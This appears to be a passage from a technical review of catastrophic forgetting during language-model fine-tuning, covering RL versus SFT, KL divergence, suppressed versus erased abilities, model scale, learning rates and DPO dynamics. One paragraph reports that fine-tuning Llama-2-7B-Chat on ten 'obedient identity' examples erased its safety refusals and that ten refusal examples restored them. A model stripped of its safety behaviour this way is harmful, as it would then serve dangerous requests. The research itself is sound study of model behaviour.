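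They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, while the SFT runs on mathematics and chemistry used correct answers from larger models. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

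Scores on the other tests hardly changed as the model improved at its new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline in these scores. In chemistry and tool use, the model kept some of its other abilities at first, then lost them quickly as it approached its highest accuracy, much like the two-weight model in the last steps of its training. These SFT runs lasted only one or two epochs, so the forgetting did not come from many passes over the same data.

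Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network, which they could train hundreds of times, to find out what predicts forgetting. The network had learned to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the correct parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing.

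A curve based on KL divergence, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, which fits the point that a nearby solution can still forget. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. (These figures use the divergence from the original model to the trained one, the reverse of the France calculation. In the image network, the other direction explained 93%.)

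They also tested whether SFT on better answers could avoid the problem. For each digit, they calculated the mix of correct labels that would keep the network closest to its original predictions, and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network that had already been through reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning itself. The SFT loss is therefore not harmful in itself, and forgetting depends largely on how far the example answers are from what the model would have produced.

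Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by making wrong answers less likely. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested this effect separately from that of training on the model's own (on-policy) answers. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, forgot about as much as SFT. This suggests that old abilities are protected by on-policy answers rather than by training against wrong ones, and that preference optimisation on fixed pairs may not offer the same protection. However, these results come from only one task.

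### Does KL divergence explain forgetting?

The size of a model's shift on the new task can predict forgetting well without causing it. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain why a large shift should damage unrelated abilities, and later work has found weaker links between shift size and forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that GRPO changes the model less and causes less forgetting than SFT. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation, and larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. Some of the scatter may be measurement error, since each divergence estimate used 100 examples.

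Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the model. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, then searched for its circuit, the set of internal components that produces its answers. They considered only attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each question they made a variant with, for example, the answer options swapped. They then replaced some heads' activity on the original question with their activity on the variant, looking for a small set of heads for which this was enough to change the model's answer.

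The original model's circuit had 297 heads (51.6% of the total). After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68%. In the runs that did best on the new task, the gap widened with training. The share of the original circuit retained under SFT fell from 63.5% after one epoch to 59.0% after two, while the share retained under reinforcement learning rose from 69.8% to 72.5%. In runs that scored low on the new task, the two methods were similar.

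These percentages are less precise than they look. A random selection of 265 of the model's heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, so the SFT figure of 52% is not far above chance. SFT may have reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search may find somewhat different heads each time. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also tested only one model, and they identified the circuit using chemistry questions, so they did not directly measure the components behind the abilities that declined.

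Some independent evidence suggests that SFT changes a model's internals more than reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, although the models had similar accuracy on the new task.

In the circuit study, the reinforcement learning model forgot less than the SFT model despite having the larger KL divergence, which challenges the idea that KL divergence explains forgetting. If the result holds up, a model can change its outputs a good deal while keeping the mechanisms behind its old abilities. But Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on tests of old abilities, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint, so some of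 that model's better retention could be recovery from SFT. KL divergence on the new task is still a useful warning of forgetting, but the evidence that it fully explains forgetting is not strong.

### Are abilities erased or only suppressed?

A model that no longer answers in French may have lost the ability, or may still have it but not use it. The formal definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because the loss rises in both. The difference matters to developers because a suppressed ability should take much less training to restore.

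Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt could bring back abilities that a model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning, without teaching them again. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, they argued that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the fine-tuning task rather than overwriting the old knowledge. Recovering an ability this way proves that it survived, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the ability is gone, because another prompt might have worked.

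In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, such as their dates of birth. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

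To test whether the model still had the facts, the researchers fine-tuned it for one epoch on questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so this retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. If the model had lost the facts, its accuracy should have stayed near zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they started from a checkpoint in the first 150 steps, and to 96% even when they started from the end of the second round of fine-tuning. The model had kept almost all the facts but had lost the ability to produce them in response to a question.

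This recovery required some retraining, but it is hard to explain if the knowledge was destroyed, because one person's date of birth can't be inferred from another's.

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%. However, refusal is a simple behaviour, and the model might have learned it again from those ten examples. This makes the experiment less convincing than the one with biographies, which rules out relearning.

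Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recovered old facts without retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on documents about invented people and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The old facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so those the model could recall again must have survived the collapse.

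One explanation for the forgetting is that the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, and the early updates push every answer towards it. Suppose the model scores "Paris" at 5, "Rome" at 3 and a company name at 2 when asked for the capital of France. If fine-tuning on facts about employers adds 4 to the score of every company name, the company name now scores 6 and becomes the model's answer. "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome", so the model has kept the fact even though it answers incorrectly.

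If this is right, removing the shared push should bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest single component from the total change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts.

When the new documents were about real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared push continued to help with the new task and training never reversed it. Ordinary SFT data is probably more like these documents than the ones about invented people, because its prompts and answers usually have a lot in common. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained language model, and they note that the two sets of documents differed in other ways.

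Both sides of the dispute could be right about different stages of training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training with half of the grammar's rules removed. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the removed rules, but could still interpret those rules when they appeared in the context and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

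The gradual forgetting seems to come from noise. Each batch of examples moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and with no old data to correct them, these small random changes accumulate. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the loss function so that it stopped pushing down tokens the model had already suppressed. The old representations still decayed at the same rate, so continued suppression was not the cause.

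A similar pattern appeared in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. When French was reintroduced before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but afterwards it relearned French much less readily. The evidence from existing models is weaker. In the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, a similar separation appeared only in some cases.

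Luo and colleagues place the results of Kotha and Zheng in the period between suppression and erasure. This is a plausible way to reconcile them, and a reason to worry about long SFT runs even when the early damage is reversible. But the number of steps is a poor predictor of when erasure begins. The bilingual model began to lose its French after about 100 steps, whereas the biography model still had 96% of its facts after a far longer run at a very low learning rate.

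A developer can find out which kind of forgetting has occurred by repeating Zheng and colleagues' test, which means retraining the model briefly on some of the old material and then testing it on items that the retraining could not have taught. This works well for separate facts but is less conclusive for a skill such as French, because practice on some sentences helps with others. For skills, the speed of recovery is better evidence. If French returns after a few dozen training steps, the model must have kept most of it, since no model could learn the language from scratch that quickly.

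## How model size, pretraining length and learning rate affect forgetting

A small model has fewer weights to share among its abilities, so training it on a new task seems more likely to disturb them. The first studies of pretrained networks supported this. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports a similar benefit from widening a network's layers.

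Researchers have since reported conflicting results for language models, partly because they measure forgetting in different ways. They have also found that pretraining length and learning rate have large effects on forgetting.

### Do small models forget more?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. They fine-tuned four BLOOMZ models, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters, on five tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the original score, averaged over the five stages. On general knowledge, the drop was 9.5% for the smallest model and 18.4% for the largest.

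Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. On the knowledge test, the smallest model started at 27.2%, only about two points above the 25% expected from guessing, while the largest started at 33.1%. All four ended within about a point of 25%, so they lost nearly all the knowledge the test could detect.

Reading comprehension is a better basis for comparison because every model started well above the guessing level, which is again 25%. The last column of the table gives each model's drop in score as a share of how far its original score was above 25%.

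| BLOOMZ model | Before | After | Points lost | Share of score above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.77% | 27.28% | 9.5 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 42.65% | 30.09% | 12.6 | 71% |
| 3B | 48.29% | 31.38% | 16.9 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.79% | 33.05% | 15.7 | 66% |

The smallest model lost the fewest points but the largest share of its measurable ability. On the reasoning tests, losses adjusted in a similar way for measurable ability show no clear trend with model size. The largest model finished with the highest score in all three areas, so these results are poor evidence that larger models are more fragile.

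Model size was not the biggest influence on forgetting. Among four models with about 7 billion parameters, from the BLOOM and LLaMA families, the average drop in general knowledge ranged from 13.5% to 34.6%, a wider range than across the four sizes of BLOOMZ.

Measuring loss instead of accuracy avoids the guessing problem. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on ordinary text from one of twelve domains, took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and measured how much the loss on pretraining text had risen. When the fine-tuning data contains no pretraining text, their formula for this rise is

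$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. The other constants depend on the domain. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. A hundred times as much fine-tuning data makes the first term about four times as large, because training takes longer to reach its lowest validation loss and the model drifts further. On these papers, small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

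This experiment doesn't isolate size either. Bethune and colleagues gave every model 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the larger models had also read more text. They also fine-tuned the two largest models at a lower learning rate. The BLOOMZ models, however, all trained at the same rate, which may have been too high for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. An earlier scaling law, by Kalajdzievski in 2024, is less useful here because it came from parameter-efficient fine-tuning of an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model, not from a range of model sizes.

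In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by pretraining models of different sizes to the same loss, so that no model had more performance to lose. They then fine-tuned each model to the same loss on new text. The larger models forgot less, with or without a penalty for changing their predictions on old text. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. Small models probably forget more than equally good larger ones, but there is little evidence for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

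### Longer pretraining can make forgetting worse

A small model needs more pretraining than a larger one to reach the same loss, and the extra training may make it easier to damage during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on assistant conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

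They named this effect catastrophic overtraining. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of 2% or 3%, but it is surprising that 700 billion extra tokens made the final model worse at all. The result also depended on the fine-tuning task. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining still helped with the new task but made the model forget more of its old abilities.

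Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

The ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters matters because developers now train small models for a very long time to make them more capable without making them more expensive to run. Marek and colleagues estimate that pretraining uses compute most efficiently at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but some current models have been trained on up to 60,000. If this ratio determines when longer pretraining becomes harmful, many of these models are well past the point where the harm began in OLMo-1B. But no one has shown that the same threshold applies to them, and their data and training schedules differ.

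Checkpoints from a single run are also an imperfect test, because the pretraining learning rate falls as the token count rises. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights, and the same amount did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to those models.

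Choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model helped only in some cases. Very long pretraining still worsened predictions on pretraining text in four of six tasks, and performance on the fine-tuning task itself in two. A lower learning rate could delay the damage, but the model learned less of the new task.

Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network to explain how extra learning can leave a model worse off. This network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2$, but it also gives noise in the weights a new way to do harm. If the network has $d$ dimensions and the noise has size $\gamma$, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

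$$2d\gamma^2 s - s^2$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds about 1 in damage from noise, so it is worth learning. A pattern of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but adds 0.15 in damage, so the loss after the noise would be lower if pretraining had stopped before the network learned it. This example uses random noise, but a similar proof covers fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task.

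### Comparing learning rates at the same SFT loss

A model trained at a low learning rate may forget less only because it has learned less. Rofin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models at the same SFT training loss. They trained four one-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), each at a range of constant learning rates until it overfitted. At any given SFT loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

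They then looked at how far each model's internal representations had drifted. At a given layer, a model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and most of the variation between texts lies along a limited number of directions. Rofin and colleagues found the $k$ main directions before and after fine-tuning and calculated the mean angle between the two sets:

$$\text{mean principal angle} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos c_i$$

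Here $c_i$ is the cosine of the $i$-th angle between the sets. If fine-tuning leaves the directions unchanged, every cosine is 1 and the mean angle is 0. Higher learning rates produced larger angles at the same SFT loss, which means the models' representations had changed more.

To find out why, Rofin and colleagues examined individual updates early in training. They moved the weights gradually from their position before an update to their position after it, measuring the loss and the angle along the way. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell more and more slowly.

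Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by only 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three short steps, with 3 degrees of rotation in total, or two long ones, with 4 degrees. The extra rotation from longer steps accumulates over a whole run.

This comparison used training loss, so the models may not have been equally useful on new prompts. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that developers therefore can't use their results to decide how to balance forgetting against performance on the SFT task.

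### Why might pretraining make a model more fragile?

Rofin and colleagues link the effect of the learning rate to catastrophic overtraining through sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. In a model with one weight $w$ and loss $\lambda w^2/2$, the sharpness is $\lambda$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

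If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started. Training at learning rate $\eta$ therefore can't settle in a region sharper than $2/\eta$. In many neural networks, sharpness rises during training to about this limit and then hovers there. Pretraining usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and a tenfold cut raises the limit tenfold, so the model can move into much sharper regions, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage.

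The hypothesis can be tested because some developers keep the pretraining learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it at the end. If the number of tokens were the only cause, sharpness and forgetting should rise steadily throughout. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In two models with this schedule, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness stayed flat and then jumped when the rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, forgetting and the change in representations also jumped at that point in pretraining.

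However, they could not confirm that lowering the learning rate increases sharpness. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 from one checkpoint for 2,000 steps, keeping the rate constant in one run and lowering it to zero in the other. Sharpness should have risen only in the second run, but it stayed similar in both and fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that replacing the original pretraining data may have affected the result. Either is possible, but the evidence linking a falling learning rate to sharpness in large models is still only correlational.

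Marek and colleagues have more direct evidence on forgetting, though from models with only 6 million parameters. They pretrained the models to the same loss on English using different learning rates, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less English. This supports part of the hypothesis, but they didn't report the models' sharpness.

The controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues are harder to fit into this account. All their runs ended at a learning rate of zero, yet longer pretraining still made models more fragile. This may be because a longer schedule spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to build up. The number of tokens may also have an effect of its own.

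### How much does a lower learning rate help?

Developers who start from a finished base model can't change how it was pretrained, but they can choose the learning rate for fine-tuning. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learning rates for fine-tuning models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to classify products in online searches. A rate of $10^{-6}$ usually performed about as well on the task as $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$, and preserved much more of the model's general ability. They argue that many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from learning rates that were too high.

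Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting for a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task. With step size $\lambda$ (not the sharpness above), the loss on old data rises by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged, so the formula doesn't promise that a very low rate will remove forgetting altogether. Marek and colleagues saw a similar limit in practice. Below a certain rate, further cuts made training take proportionally more steps without reducing forgetting.

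The highest safe learning rate also depends on the content of the examples. The analysis by Lin and colleagues suggests that the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. If a written-out solution contains 100 such tokens and a bare label contains 4, the label allows a step five times as large. In their product experiments, a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ indeed worked about as well as $10^{-6}$ when the model learned only labels, but not when it also learned the reasoning.

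In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a lower learning rate reduced forgetting while keeping most of the gain in mathematics. Fine-tuning at $2\times10^{-5}$ raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 11.3% to 22.1%, but cut its instruction-following score from 73.9% to 54.4%. At $5\times10^{-6}$, the model scored 21.3% on AIME and 68.9% on instruction following.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found similar trade-offs in Qwen2.5-7B, using both a lower learning rate and a smaller batch (fewer examples per update). With these settings, the model scored about one point lower on a tool-use task but retained about nine more points on tests of other abilities.

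Their work also weakens some of the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They revisited training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the case in *Retaining by Doing* where SFT caused the most forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. *RL's Razor* is less open to this criticism because it covered many settings for each method.

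A lower learning rate did not always solve the problem, though. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer bar exam questions, the SFT settings with the best overall balance raised its exam score by 23.3 points but lowered its score on other abilities by 9.9. Limiting that loss to 3 points reduced the gain to 7.3.

Lowering a high learning rate is better than stopping training earlier, because the severe forgetting that Joshi and colleagues observed began early in training. Their main runs all lasted only two epochs. Most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or mathematical solutions, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Studies that rely on multiple-choice tests, including those on BLOOMZ and those by Rofin and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much practical ability a model has lost.

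In at least one experiment, a lower learning rate led to more forgetting. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a larger model, for one epoch, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$. But the model trained at the lower rate had also learned much less, scoring 28.7% on AIME 2024 compared with 44.3% at the higher rate. Instruction following recovered in their longer runs, so the lower-rate model may have been closer to its lowest score when training stopped. Comparing models after a fixed number of epochs can make a low rate look more harmful than it is.

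### Is limited capacity enough to explain forgetting?

A simpler explanation would be that small models forget because they have no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a one-billion-parameter model could hold 250 to 500 megabytes of information. If pretraining has used all of this, the model can't store new information without losing some of what it already learned.

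Limited capacity can make some forgetting unavoidable. In one experiment, a 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish well without getting worse at English, even when training penalised changes to its predictions on English text. A model of the same size pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English.

But capacity doesn't explain why the same model forgets different amounts at different learning rates, as Rofin and colleagues found at equal SFT loss. On the bar exam, SFT gained 7.3 points within the 3-point limit, while self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the example, gained 18.5 within the same limit. Qwen2.5-7B evidently had room to learn more than SFT had taught it. Joshi and colleagues also found severe forgetting at some settings in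 the 14-billion-parameter version, so doubling the size did not remove the problem.

It is unclear how much more today's small models can learn before they must lose old abilities. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting, but a penalty for changing the model's predictions on general text removed nearly all of it. This model therefore had the capacity for one more programming language, but they did not test how many further tasks it could learn before forgetting became unavoidable.

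## How direct preference optimisation depends on the SFT checkpoint

A long SFT run can make a model forget abilities that the preference data may not cover. It can also change how well DPO works, because the SFT checkpoint is normally both the starting model and the reference policy. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes SFT-then-DPO runs on Llama-3.1-8B that use this setup.

### The DPO loss

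Take a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and write $\pi_\theta$ for the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. The margin, $m$, is how much more log-probability the chosen answer has gained than the rejected one since training began:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

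The loss for the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1. A larger margin brings this number closer to 1 and the loss closer to 0.

The setting $\beta$ determines how much a given margin $m$ affects the loss. Reducing the loss to 0.1 requires a margin of about 22.5 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4.5 if $\beta$ is 0.5. Each update is proportional to $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta m))$, which shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence. A larger $\beta$ makes the updates shrink while the model is still close to the reference policy.

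Because of the reference policy, the loss measures only what has changed since SFT. If the SFT model already gives the chosen answer ten times the probability of the rejected one, the margin still starts at zero. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer from 0.10 to 0.01, the margin rises to 1.61 and the loss goes down, although the model is now half as likely to give the chosen answer.

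### Why the loss does not reveal over-training

At the first step, the model and the reference policy are identical. Both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(0) = -\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

The initial loss is the same after one epoch of SFT or fifty, so a developer can't learn anything about over-training from it. The factor $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta m))$ also starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, whatever the checkpoint.

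The loss can be just as uninformative after training has started. Suppose SFT has taught a model to answer the France prompt with "Paris.", and the developer now wants polite full sentences. The chosen answer is "The capital of France is Paris." and the rejected one is "Paris, obviously." A moderately trained model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.50, the rejected answer 0.30 and the short answer "Paris." 0.20, while an over-trained model gives them 0.015, 0.005 and 0.98.

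Suppose the chosen answer's logit (its score before the softmax) now rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 1. In this illustration each logit can move separately, whereas a real model computes them all from shared weights.

| | Moderate, before | Moderate, after | Over-trained, before | Over-trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
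| Short answer from SFT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.958 |
| Loss with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.693 | 0.598 |

Both margins grow by 2, so both losses fall to the same value, and the two runs would look equally successful on a training chart. But the moderate model now gives the chosen answer 80% of the time, while the over-trained model still outputs "Paris." about 96% of the time.

The over-trained model could still reach a probability of one half for the chosen answer, with a loss of 0.36, if the two logits each moved by about 4.2. But that is a much larger change, and in a real model it would probably disturb more of the other answers.

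The example also assumes that SFT taught an answer outside the preference pair. Many developers instead run SFT on the chosen answers. Longer SFT then makes the chosen answer likely and leaves the rejected one with very little probability, which can cause a different problem.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, the lost probability goes mainly to whichever answer was most likely before, and other answers can lose probability too. They call this the squeezing effect.

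Their analysis starts with a softmax classifier in which only the final layer learns. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ and $z_i$ its logit. A step of size $s$ that pushes down answer $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i \;\text{ for } i \neq y, \qquad \Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest answer gets the biggest boost. With a step size of 1, pushing down the rejected answer in the two models above gives the following probabilities:

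| | Moderate, before | Moderate, after | Over-trained, before | Over-trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0007 |
| Short answer from SFT | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.993 |

In the moderate model, the chosen answer was already the most likely, and it gained most of the probability that the rejected answer lost. In the over-trained model, the rejected answer already had almost no probability, yet the step cut the chosen answer's probability by more than half. The short answer gained probability from both the chosen and rejected answers.

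Ren and Sutherland proved that in a single training step of this simple classifier, the answer that training pushes down always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining answers always gains some. Their other conclusions are trends, which they support with approximations and simulations. Squeezing tends to be stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, and when the rejected answer is already less likely. Both conditions should become more common as SFT continues.

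In one simulation, Ren and Sutherland used 50 possible answers, a few of them much more likely than the rest. When they lowered the probability of the most likely answer, the other likely answers gained what it lost. When they instead lowered the probability of an answer that started at about 0.00001, the top answer became much more likely and all the others became less likely, including some that had been fairly likely.

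*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related explanation. Downward pushes widen the gap between the model's predictions and the training target fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. The paper's remedy is a version of DPO that penalises this curvature.

### When do the upward and downward pushes cancel?

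The squeezing calculation leaves out half of DPO, which pushes the chosen answer up whenever it pushes the rejected one down. Let $p$ be the model's list of next-token probabilities, and let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be lists with a 1 for the chosen or rejected token and 0 everywhere else. While the two answers share the same text so far, the model makes the same prediction for both, and the combined push on the logits is proportional to

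$$(e^+ - p) - (e^- - p) = e^+ - e^-$$

The softmax terms, $p$, cancel, so only the logits of the two tokens change. The first table shows this effect, with the dominant answer losing a little probability.

The cancellation stops once the answers diverge, as Ren explained in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier work. If the chosen answer begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe", the pushes on the shared first token cancel completely. The text before the second token is also the same in both answers, so training raises the logit for "think", lowers the one for "don't" and leaves the others unchanged.

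At the third position, the model is predicting what follows "I think" in one answer and "I don't" in the other. These predictions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, are different, and the two pushes become

$$e^+ - p^+ \;\text{ after "I think"}, \qquad p^- - e^- \;\text{ after "I don't"}$$

The chosen answer no longer cancels the $p^-$ term, so pushing down "believe" raises whichever other token is already most likely after "I don't". Some cancellation may remain if the model represents the two contexts similarly, but it weakens as the answers diverge.

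Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs in paired training, using a small model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicted each token from the one before it. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Pushing up the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, but also pushing down the rejected sequences with equal strength made the predictions more concentrated. Ren attributes this to upward pushes raising many different tokens, while downward pushes keep adding probability to the tokens that are already dominant.

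### DPO after one or ten epochs of SFT

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, ran SFT on the chosen answers, and then ran DPO on the pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of other responses, such as paraphrases, answers to unrelated questions and shuffled words.

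During SFT, the chosen answers became steadily more likely. The rejected answers also became more likely at first, because they resembled the chosen ones, but their probability later fell. A short SFT run can therefore raise the probability of the rejected answers, while a long one lowers it to a level where squeezing should be stronger.

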